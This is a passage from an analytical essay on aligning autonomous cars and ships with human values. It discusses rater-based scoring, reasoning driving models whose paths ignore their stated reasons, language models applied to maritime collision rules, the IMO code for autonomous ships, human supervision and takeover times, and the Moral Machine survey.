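The minimum score of 4 causes a different problem, because a path that ends in a crash scores no lower than a harmless path that no rater considered. Suppose a cautious path always scores 7, while a bolder one scores 10 if a gap stays open and 4 if the car crashes. If the bolder path crashed half the time, both would average 7, and a system trained on this score would favor neither. If crashes scored 0 instead, the bolder path would have to succeed 70% of the time to match the cautious one, which still allows far too many crashes.

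The raters would presumably find both standards unacceptable. They judged one path at a time and never said how often a car may crash. Somebody also wrote a trade-off into the deductions in advance, making the one for a safety fault equal to those for needless braking and inefficiency combined. Rating paths therefore brings in human judgement but still relies on a written objective.

### Training a car to give reasons

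A vision-language model (VLM) might help with situations that are rare in driving data. Recorded driving may contain no examples of a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but text from the internet contains many descriptions of this. The difficulty is turning that knowledge into a path for the vehicle to follow.

NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 to write out a reason before choosing a path. The researchers started with a vision-language model that could already answer questions about physical scenes. They used recorded driving to teach it to predict paths, then trained it on examples that paired a driving decision with its causes.

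Earlier collections of such examples were often useless. Some examples told the driver to "be cautious" without naming an action, some gave sunny weather as a reason to keep going, and some explained a decision by something that happened later in the video. NVIDIA's labellers therefore had to identify the moment of decision and use only what was visible before it. They chose from fixed lists at most one decision about speed, such as yielding, and at most one about steering, such as changing lanes. They then recorded the causes and combined them with the decisions into a short explanation.

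A labeller might record that the man at the kerb is facing the crossing, that his intention is uncertain, and that the car yields. The labeller is not allowed to mention that the man stepped out two seconds later. This rule is sensible, but the explanation is still the labeller's guess about why the original driver slowed down.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded good paths, explanations that another AI model judged to be good, and agreement between the path and the explanation. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved the explanations' quality by 45% and their consistency with the car's actions by 37%. Compared with a version that predicted only paths, the model was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

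If the stated reason determines the path, engineers regain some of the insight they lose with an end-to-end network, because they could read why the car drove past the man at the kerb instead of guessing from its behaviour. However, the 37% improvement does not measure how often the reason and the path agree.

### Paths that ignore the reasons

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the driving of ten models, including two later versions of Alpamayo, matched their written explanations. The researchers recorded 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, with accidents, roadworks, bad weather and fast overtaking. They used a small language model to identify the steering and speed actions in each explanation, then compared these with the path the driving model produced. An explanation might, for example, describe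 slowing down and steering left around a closed lane, while the path goes straight on at the same speed.

Each explanation contained four actions. The best of the ten models matched all four in only half of the scenes, and the worst did so in 3%. The researchers also scored the paths from 0 to 10, where 10 is close to an expert's path, 4 is safe but ignores the instruction, and 0 is a crash. The table shows the results for the four models built for driving.

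| Model | All stated actions matched | Path score | Score when software carries out the stated actions | Score without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |

Alpamayo 2 planned better than any other model in the test but rarely did everything it had written. Matching all four actions is a strict standard, but on average 56% of its individual actions did match. The last column is more worrying, because removing the reasoning barely changed any of the paths. Wagner and colleagues also made the two Alpamayo models write increasingly random explanations until the text was nonsense, but the quality of the paths fell only moderately. The paths probably depend mostly on the camera images.

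Alpamayo's explanation could therefore badly mislead an investigator who read it after a crash. It might describe a sensible decision to yield that had little to do with the path the car took.

Engineers could instead make the written decision control the car. When Wagner and colleagues had simple software carry out the stated actions, eight of the ten models scored better. They conclude that most of these models reason better than they drive. This may overstate how well the models reason, since the software always produces a smooth path and the weakest planners gained the most from it.

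The two Alpamayo models got worse, possibly because their reasons were worse than their paths. But the words may also have been too coarse, since "steer slightly left" leaves out most of what a good driver does with the wheel. When the researchers reduced the expert driver's own path to the same kind of actions and had the software carry them out, it scored only 5.93.

All these scores come from planned paths that no car drove. This matters because Zhu and colleagues' planner got its best scores for planned paths when it drove worst. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with results from a simulator where the car did drive, and found a correlation of 0.59. That is higher than the correlation for distance from the expert's path, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the simulator results.

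### Asking a language model about the COLREGs

Language models seem well suited to collision rules that people wrote for other people. Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on these rules in a simulation. They explained the rules in its instructions rather than training it on maritime data. The simulator supplied the other ship's relative heading and range, the time and distance to the closest approach, a risk score, and any manoeuvre already under way. GPT-4 returned the type of encounter, whether to give way or stand on, and a reason. Conventional software steered the ship.

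Agyei and colleagues report that the ship complied with the COLREGs in several test encounters. But they had already made many of the difficult judgements themselves. They chose the thresholds for danger, including 60 seconds to the closest approach and a distance of 250 metres. GPT-4 mostly had to sort each encounter into one of three categories, which ordinary code can do faster.

As printed, one of their formulas classifies angles between 6 and 112 degrees as overtaking, so it would wrongly classify the earlier crossing of ships A and B as overtaking. This is probably a misprint, but if GPT-4's instructions contained the same error, GPT-4 could follow it and apply the wrong rule, or ignore it and get the right answer in a way nobody had specified.

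A language model's general knowledge should be more useful for hazards that don't appear in a list of ranges and headings. For instance, a blue-and-white flag on a buoy can mean divers are in the water, but radar shows only a small object to steer around.

### Forty scenes in a harbour

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested VLMs on hazards of this kind. Their system chooses a fallback manoeuvre, a short, cautious action until a human operator takes over, and lets the operator override it at any moment, as the draft maritime code required. Software identifies the water in one image from a forward-facing camera and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some margin. The VLM sees the numbered paths and picks one, or zero to hold position. Its instructions are to prefer zero when uncertain.

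The researchers used 40 scenes from a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour. Ten had a diver flag and ten had a person in the water. The other twenty were real images to which an AI image editor had added a fire or a sign, such as one forbidding entry.

At least 11 people rated each scene from the same picture. They marked every option they found acceptable, including holding position, and chose one as best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters marked it (7 out of 11). To count as best, it also needed "best" votes from at least a quarter of the raters and at least half as many as the most popular option. If 11 votes split 6, 3 and 2, the first two options could both count as best. A scene could have up to three best options.

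Christensen and colleagues tried 21 combinations of model and settings. They asked each one three times per scene and used the majority answer, defaulting to holding position if there was no majority. OpenAI's GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting did best. The table compares it with two simple rules that ignore what the scene means.

| Scenes | GPT-5: acceptable / best | Always hold position | Always keep to starboard |
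|---|---|---|---|
| 10 diver flags | 6 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| 10 people in the water | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| 10 added fires | 8 / 6 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| 10 added signs | 8 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 1 / 0 |
| All 40, acceptable (95% interval) | 68% (52–80%) | 45% (31–60%) | 50% (35–65%) |
| All 40, best (95% interval) | 48% (33–63%) | 38% (24–53%) | 13% (5–26%) |

GPT-5 clearly chose a best path more often than the starboard rule did. The other comparisons are uncertain because the intervals overlap, though overlap does not prove that two methods are equally good, especially when both face the same scenes. GPT-5 made seven more acceptable choices than the starboard rule. The counts for each hazard imply that in at least ten scenes GPT-5 chose acceptably and the rule did not, and that in at least three scenes only the rule did. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as ten to three,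 in either direction, about once in 11 tries. The counts also allow a split of 15 to 8, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about once in five tries.

The 68% is probably also too high, because the researchers picked the best of 21 results on the same 40 scenes. GPT-5 scored only 58% on its medium reasoning setting and 55% on high, and it is hard to see why more reasoning would lower its score so much.

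GPT-5's advantage over the starboard rule in acceptable choices came entirely from the edited images. In the 20 scenes with real hazards, it made 11 acceptable choices to the rule's 14, though it chose a best path in six of those scenes and the rule in only one. GPT-5 outperformed holding position by more on the real hazards (11 acceptable choices to 5) than on the edited images (16 to 13), so its understanding of the scenes seems to have helped. But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the added fires and signs may be easier to spot than real ones.

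### Seeing the flag and steering clear of it

The diver flags were the hardest hazard for the models. The researchers had each model describe the hazard, explain why it mattered and suggest an action, then used another instance of GPT-5 to compare these answers with a human-written description. About 64% of the answers about diver flags were in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker. The flag was small and unusually placed on a blue buoy, but divers' flags won't always be easy to see.

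Some models described the scene well but still chose badly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 for its descriptions, close to the top score of 0.87. Yet its counts of acceptable and best choices were identical to those of the hold-position rule for every type of hazard, which suggests that it hardly ever chose to move. Writing "keep well clear of the divers" is easier than choosing path 11, which requires working out where each line on the picture would take the boat.

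GPT-5 also took a median of 16 seconds to answer. In that time the research vessel, at its cautious speed of one knot, would move about 8 metres, but a ship at 15 knots would move more than 120. A minimal reasoning setting cut the delay to about 7 seconds, and at that setting 60% of the model's choices were acceptable and 40% were the best ones.

Christensen and colleagues also simulated what would happen near the fires. After a minute, the boat was on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire than at the start, whereas keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. Individual results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther away. In five trials on the water with a diver flag, the whole system worked from alert to human takeover, but a person triggered the alert by hand and the model took around 30 seconds.

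These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be faster and better at recognising flags. Showing that would take many more than 40 scenes, preferably with real hazards.

### When the raters are wrong

A system that matched the raters perfectly could still make an unsafe choice, because a path can count as acceptable even when 4 out of 11 people did not accept it. Following the majority seems reasonable if those four were just more cautious than the others, but if only they noticed the diver flag, a system trained on the vote would learn the majority's mistake.

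One remedy is to show raters more than the machine can see. Waymo's raters can watch the whole clip, including what happens after the decision. This helps them spot hazards, but it also gives them hindsight. A path that passes close to a pedestrian may look fine because the pedestrian happened to stand still. Other people in the clip were also reacting to what the car did, and might have behaved differently if it had taken the path under review. NVIDIA avoided hindsight by limiting its labellers to what was visible before the decision, though they may then miss things that only became clear later.

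Xu and colleagues checked that the score rose as they improved a planner. Training on rare scenes, adding cameras and making several attempts at each path raised it from 7.14 to 7.39. That shows the score responds to changes engineers expect to help, but it would be useful to know whether planners with higher scores also hurt or frighten fewer people. A company with Waymo's mileage could investigate this by comparing scores with near misses and complaints.

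Raters also have the same habits as other drivers. If most of them think a metre is plenty of room for a cyclist, a car trained on their ratings will leave a metre. A company could recruit more cyclists as raters or tell all raters to require a wider gap. Either would probably improve the driving, but the company would be deciding whose judgement counts.

Christensen and colleagues suggest that autonomous ships learn from the operators who take control of them, much as Treloar and colleagues proposed for unfamiliar situations. Each takeover would record a difficult scene and how the operator responded, and the operator would have seen the outcome. These records would be more informative than ratings of still pictures, but they would be missing whenever the operator failed to notice the hazard or took over too late.

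## The view that people must keep control

The main reason to have an operator who can take over from a ship's software is to prevent accidents, though each takeover also leaves a useful record for training. Nobody can guarantee what a navigation system will do in a situation its designers did not foresee. Some people conclude that a person must always be able to correct the system, and that someone must be responsible for what it does.

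Human correction protects people in immediate danger. If a ferry's software mistakes a diver's flag for an ordinary marker, a person who recognises the flag can steer away before anyone knows why the software was wrong. Answerability matters after an accident, because a cyclist injured by a human driver can demand an explanation and take the driver to court, but can do neither with a neural network. People who expect to answer for accidents also have a reason to be careful when they decide where a machine may operate.

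People can keep control without driving the car themselves, which helps answer the objection that they are worse drivers than the software. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and letting an average driver in each car overrule it could easily make them less safe.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a broader idea called meaningful human control, which *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies to driving. Meaningful human control has two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people concerned, including their plans, intentions and values. The second, tracing, is that an informed person can be held responsible for that behaviour.

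A car tracks the reasons of a man waiting at the kerb if it slows because he wants to cross, and would have driven on if he had been waiting for a bus. If it slowed because of a shadow, it would not be tracking his reasons. Tracing requires that someone at the company or the regulator understood how the car responds to people at the kerb and accepted responsibility for allowing it on the road.

A driverless car could in principle meet both conditions for meaningful human control, while a car with an attentive supervisor could fail both if its software ignores people at kerbs and the supervisor doesn't know this. Meaningful human control is therefore a more plausible standard for robotaxis than requiring a driver. It is also harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a car has a steering wheel but not whether its software responds to the right reasons.

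### Scoring an illegal overtake

Suryana and colleagues propose a way to check tracking and test it on a simulated version of a real case. A Tesla running the company's driver-assistance software had stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, while a human driver chose to overtake. In the simulation, the cyclist travels at 5 km/h on a rural road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic.

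Three people have one reason each. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough room and dislikes having a car behind her for long. The score for a possible path is

*S* = *B* × (*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃)

Each *F* is one person's mark (from 0 to 1) for the path, averaged over its duration. The weights *w* add up to 1 and determine how much each person counts. *B* is a balance factor that equals 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 if anyone has no weight.

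The car could overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. When everyone's views had equal weight, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind.

Suppose the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist give the small gap invented scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and staying behind 1, 0.3 and 0.4. With equal weights, the small gap averages 0.80 and staying behind 0.57. If the driver and the cyclist always have equal weights, staying behind wins only when the policymaker has more than 80% of the total weight, so a small change in the weights near that point can reverse the car's choice.

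Oddly, the narrowest pass came out best when the cyclist counted as much as anyone else, probably because of the formulas behind the marks. The policymaker's mark is 1 while the car is in its lane and e^(−0.2*d*) when it is *d* metres over the line. The driver's mark is e^(−0.2*t*) once the car has been stuck behind the cyclist for *t* seconds beyond the driver's patience. One metre over the line therefore lowers the policymaker's mark by 18%, and one second of impatience lowers the driver's mark by the same amount.

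But a car can go only a few metres over the line, whereas it can follow a cyclist for a long time. The policymaker's mark is still 0.70 when the car is in the middle of the oncoming lane, 1.75 metres over the line, while the driver's mark drops to 0.14 once the car has followed the cyclist for ten seconds too long. The cyclist's mark similarly falls to 0.82 while the car is a metre closer than she wants, and to 0.14 if it stays close for ten seconds longer than she likes. A close pass is also brief, so averaging over the whole path makes it count for even less.

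Many cyclists would presumably accept a longer wait to get another metre of room. Suryana and colleagues cite studies showing that drivers grow impatient and that cyclists become uncomfortable when a car follows them. These findings support the general shape of the curves, but they do not seem to establish the rate of 0.2, which determines how a metre compares with a second.

The balance factor is supposed to stop designers from ignoring anyone. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, the printed formula gives a factor of 0.40. (Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, the result of skipping a division in the formula.) But the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and cannot change which path is chosen. At most, a regulator could use it to spot lopsided weights.

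The framework could still help with tracing. An investigator could work backwards from a car's path to the weights that would make that path the best choice, without seeing the company's code, and then ask the company whether it meant to use those weights. Suryana and colleagues don't endorse the illegal overtake, and they acknowledge that a police officer may see any crossing of the line as illegal. They also leave open how to choose the weights, so the score reflects the engineers' guess at what the cyclist wants, a weakness the method shares with any other written objective.

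### IMO's code for ships

At sea, governments have tried to write human control into an international code. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the organization plans to work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

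Before then, governments and companies are to gather evidence on how well the voluntary code works. The committee's December 2026 session was due to re-establish the working group that will plan this phase. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records the view that meeting the 2030 target should not take priority over getting the rules right.

The final text of the IMO code requires an override that is simple to use, works independently of the navigation system and lets a person take control immediately. An earlier draft, which Christensen and colleagues quote, required this "at all times". The final text requires it from any place where someone can control the ship's navigation, which is a weaker guarantee. If nobody is aboard and the link to shore fails, nobody can use the override. The code therefore also requires that the link survive any single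 failure and that a ship that loses contact enter a fallback state when necessary.

Designers must show that these fallback states do not put people or other ships at intolerable risk. Liam Talbot calls this possibly the most complex part of the code in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by IMarEST, a professional body of marine engineers. A ship has to detect that it is approaching the limits of its design conditions, and someone has to produce evidence that its next action is safe. Talbot expects that to be demanding for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug working among crewed ships.

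The navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. It must also alert the master if conditions require departing from the plan. The code treats collision avoidance as a separate function, so a ship could presumably turn to avoid a crossing vessel without waiting for approval. The master therefore controls the route, but the software may choose many of the manoeuvres that put other people at risk.

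The code has no separate rule on lookout. Ships must follow the COLREGs, which require a lookout by sight and hearing, and the navigation system must continuously monitor all the information it needs. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) points out that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls, and that a February draft set no specific standard for either. The adopted navigation chapter also sets none. In fog, a small boat that radar misses may have only its horn to signal its presence, so for now a person may have to listen, perhaps from shore through microphones on the ship.

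### A master who may be ashore

Under the code, every autonomous ship has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation even when the software is navigating. The master can work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Each must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

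That satisfies tracing on paper. But suppose the software turns a ship towards a fishing boat, and the master ashore gets an alert 15 seconds before the collision. She is responsible under the code, but she did not write the software, had no reason to expect the turn and could not have stopped it in time. Holding her responsible would give the public someone to blame, but it would not meet the condition that the responsible person was properly informed.

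Other provisions make it easier to hold the right people responsible. Companies that develop or operate the software must keep it auditable and traceable to them. The ship must record its automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days. Investigators could use those records to find out whether the master ignored a clear warning or the developer sold a system with a known fault.

It is less clear who would be legally liable. Schuler lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for automated decisions among the issues that IMO's earlier review left unresolved. At the May session, one delegation wanted the code's preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability (which does not require proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. According to IMO, the committee saw no need yet for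 separate provisions on how a master may delegate duties.

### Twenty seconds or several minutes

The code requires crew and remote operators to be "always" ready to take over without putting the task at risk, and to have "ample time" to understand the situation first. Both demands are reasonable, but research on supervision suggests that meeting them together will often be hard.

Christensen and colleagues summarise studies of how well people take control of automated vessels. In some of the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found that people may well need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. At 15 km/h, a vessel travels over 80 metres in 20 seconds. Veitch and colleagues (2024) found that operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. Operators also handled takeovers worse with 20 seconds to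 respond than with 60, especially without decision-support software.

Wróbel and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about conventional merchant ships, where an officer may have to walk to the controls before acting. The answers suggest that an officer can take minutes to regain awareness and respond. The time available in a hazardous situation was also several minutes, and varied a lot. These times are estimates, not measurements. If the time needed and the time available were independent and had the same distribution, the officer would be too late about half the time.

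Today, one remote operator usually watches one vessel. The industry expects one person or a small team to supervise many, which would save much more money. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

Suppose one operator supervises several ships, and each ship needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, at random. With three ships, two or more need it at once for about ten minutes a day. With ten ships, the overlap is about two hours a day. The real figure could be higher, because fog or a failed satellite link can affect every ship in an area at once.

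The IMO code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the government concerned may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. The code also lets governments treat a remote centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the usual watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of such centres to decide this yet. The objection seems right, given how little evidence exists on supervising even three vessels.

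### A monitor in the car

Supervision should be easier when one person sits inside the car and watches only that car. In the United States, NHTSA is investigating Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, over 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that the cars were driving themselves under human supervision, but only one report mentions that the safety monitor tried to intervene. The crashes damaged property and caused one minor injury. Some of the cars changed lanes improperly or hit stationary objects, including a dumpster.

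These reports don't show how often monitors fail, because when a monitor brakes in time, there is no crash to report. In some of the crashes, another driver turned into the robotaxi, and the monitor may have been unable to do anything. A report could also leave out an attempt to intervene. But a dumpster does not appear suddenly, so the crash with one raises the question of why someone whose job was to watch the road didn't prevent it.

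Part of the reason may be that a monitor expects the car to brake by itself. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h normally slows for an obstacle at a gentle 2 m/s², so it starts braking about 17 metres away. If it fails to brake this time and the monitor needs 1.5 seconds to notice and hit the brake, the car travels another 12.5 metres. Even if she then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 12 km/h. This happens even though she was paying attention throughout, and a monitor who had been bored for three hours would probably do worse.

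She could avoid this crash by braking before the car normally would, but then she would often interrupt a car that was about to respond correctly, and the driver behind might hit it. Suppose the software makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 encounters and she corrects 8 of them. She also intervenes needlessly 100 times and causes 5 crashes, so on balance she still helps. If better software makes only 5 mistakes and she is no better at spotting them, she corrects 4 and still causes about 5 crashes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a supervisor who makes poor software safer could make good software more dangerous.

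### Help from a distance

Robotaxis without a monitor can still get help from people elsewhere. SAE's taxonomy divides this help into remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes in real time, and remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the automated driving system drives. Waymo's cars have no remote driver, so any remote help they get is assistance.

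For example, a car might stop at unexpected roadworks and send pictures to an assistant, who confirms that the lane is closed and suggests a way round. The software still has to watch for workers and other traffic as it follows that route. This works because the car can wait while the assistant thinks.

A remote assistant has no time to help when a child steps out two seconds ahead of the car. Remote assistance is useful when the software is unsure, but it does little about mistakes the software makes with confidence, because the car has to detect that it needs help. In the earlier example, the software was 90% confident that the man at the kerb did not want to cross, so it had little reason to request help. A car that fails to recognise a school bus's stop sign will also drive past without requesting help.

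There can also be too few assistants when many cars need help at once. In Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped together. If ten assistants had to help 100 cars and each car took two minutes, the last cars would block the road for 20 minutes. This assumes the assistants could get the cars moving, which may not be possible after a serious malfunction.

### Can a fallback manoeuvre buy time?

People have the least control when they most need it. If trouble develops slowly, a supervisor has time to understand it and choose a better manoeuvre, but the software also has more time to correct itself. In a sudden emergency, a supervisor who has not been steering may not know which way to turn.

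Christensen and colleagues argue that a fallback manoeuvre can give the operator more time to take over. Suppose a small ship at 12 knots is one nautical mile from a drifting boat, which it will reach in five minutes. An officer who needs six minutes to take over would be too late. If the ship promptly slows to 6 knots, the officer has nearly ten minutes, which is enough.

A car gains much less by slowing down. If the child is 30 metres ahead, cutting the speed from 50 to 20 km/h would extend the time before impact from two seconds to five at most, so the car should just brake as hard as it can. Once it has stopped, a remote assistant can take as long as necessary, provided that the car isn't creating a new emergency by blocking a railway crossing or an ambulance.

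Slowing down can be dangerous at sea too. If a stand-on vessel loses a sensor and its software slows the ship as a precaution, the ship may end up in the path the give-way vessel was going to take behind it. The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so the other crew has no duty to allow for this.

The right fallback therefore depends on the encounter, and the software has to choose it while the operator is still getting ready. Approving the options in advance, as Christensen and colleagues do, prevents the worst choices, but the best model they tested chose acceptably in only about two-thirds of harbour scenes. Better models and more carefully chosen options should improve on that. But for the first 20 seconds, everyone nearby depends on the software's choice, and somebody has to decide beforehand how often it may be wrong.

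## The view that some misalignment is unavoidable and must be made acceptable

Some philosophers and roboticists doubt that any machine will ever fully follow human values, and they want designers and regulators to work out which failures people can accept. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) is a recent statement of this view.

### Why alignment stays incomplete

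A machine could act on human values by being a moral agent, which judges right and wrong for itself, or by following values that people teach it or program into it. Van Lier and colleagues think a moral agent is unrealistic. Nobody knows how to build one, and a machine that thought for itself might develop values that differ from its makers'.

Teaching values to a machine raises four problems. Someone has to choose the values, and will leave out some people's views because nobody can consult everyone affected. The values also conflict. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, and a long one may contain contradictions. Values change over time, as attitudes to drink-driving have. And it may be impossible to encode every exception and background assumption, such as the assumption that pedestrians waiting at the kerb matter too, not only those already on the crossing.

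Van Lier and colleagues conclude that misalignment incidents will keep happening. They add that closer alignment does not guarantee acceptable behaviour, because a system that matches human values in almost every situation may still do something intolerable. Designers should therefore aim to make the residual risk (the risk that remains after precautions) acceptable.

Proponents compare managing this misalignment to building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. A residual risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm, given how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be undone. It is justified if someone can publicly defend tolerating it, including how it is distributed among people. The judgement must also stay open to revision as conditions change.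 For example, hotter weather has led to children burning themselves on playground equipment.

Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. A car will displease somebody if people disagree with its values or change their own, but it won't necessarily hurt anyone. Conflicting values and missing exceptions seem more likely to cause accidents. Engineers should also keep improving alignment even though they can't perfect it, just as governments should keep reducing road deaths even though they can't reach zero. Van Lier and colleagues still want risks reduced as far as reasonably possible. They usefully add that a company cannot defend a system just by showing that it is the best aligned one it could build.

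### From learning robots to cars and ships

Van Lier and colleagues write about robots capable of open-ended learning, which keep acquiring skills after release and may set their own intermediate goals. They contrast these robots with automated systems that follow fixed rules, such as a driverless underground train. Today's robotaxis and autonomous ships fall between the two. Many use learned policies, but their software normally changes only when the company releases a new version, so there is less uncertainty about what they might teach themselves.

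The four problems with teaching values don't depend on learning after release, so they apply to cars and ships too. The playground comparison works less well for them, because a fall in a well-designed playground rarely does lasting damage, while a car can kill. Van Lier and colleagues want incidents to have minimal consequences for society, and they say that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out every car, including those with human drivers. For road traffic, "limited risk" has to mean something like "low compared with the alternatives", which makes it much more important whether the risk is justified.

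They would introduce robots in stages, starting in bounded settings and expanding only after review. A group of experts would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, acceptable with changes, or unacceptable. Robotaxi companies have expanded city by city in a broadly similar way, but experts reviewing an autonomous ship would have far less operating data.

### Forty million choices about whom to save

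The best-known evidence that people's values conflict comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made there.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, the visitor saw a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups of one to five characters it would kill. One dilemma was entirely random, and the other twelve tested preferences about age, gender, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Varying these features at random let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

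The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, which implies that the younger group survived about three times out of four.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. But no preference reversed between men and women, rich and poor, or any other demographic groups they compared.

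The survey therefore supports the premise that people's values conflict, though less than its reputation suggests. People disagreed mostly about how strongly to favour a group. That disagreement still matters because a machine's choice can depend on the exact weights.

The respondents disagreed more sharply with officials about age. In 2017 a German ethics commission issued rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow public opinion on this, but they expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. Their respondents were volunteers who found a website, so governments can't treat the results as a vote.

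A common objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, call them rare in everyday traffic. Awad and colleagues say their frequency is extremely hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die cannot report having faced one. They think people should agree beforehand on how to resolve these dilemmas, however rare they are.

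The assumption of certainty is a bigger problem. The survey assumed that the car could always identify everyone and predict with certainty who would die, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is technologically unrealistic. Suppose that staying in lane gives a 30% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving gives a 10% chance of killing both passengers. Someone who wanted to save more lives would stay in lane if the deaths were certain, but would swerve given these probabilities, because swerving leads to fewer deaths on average (0.2 rather than 0.3). The survey didn't test whether people would accept a small risk to two people to remove a larger risk to one.

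### Dividing small risks

Cars constantly have to make this kind of choice. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist usually makes her safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes the division of risk explicit. For each possible path, it calculates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

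The harm depends partly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δ*v* = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × relative speed

where *m* is mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, her speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6. The planner also considers the angle and area of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person, but deliberately ignores age and gender.

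The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one is available. In one of the researchers' examples, this rule keeps the car behind some cyclists. The planner then scores the remaining paths for comfort, progress and four ethical principles. The principles are to reduce the average risk, keep people's risks equal, limit the worst possible harm even if it is unlikely, and give less weight to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger.

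These principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely, give the cyclist a wide gap while driving beside a stone wall, or wait and give the same gap once the wall ends. The table uses invented risks and applies only the first two principles, weighted equally.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
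| Wide pass beside the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wide pass after the wall | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The wide pass beside the wall ranks first, although waiting would be safer for the passenger and no worse for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it creates equality by making someone worse off without helping anyone. In this example, the problem disappears if equality has less than half the weight of average risk, and the planner's other terms could also change the result. But Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests and leave the final values to social consensus.

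They compared the planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under their planner, while the 100 highest risks to the car's occupants were similar under both. The harm to other road users in the crashes that occurred was also about the same, perhaps because there were few crashes.

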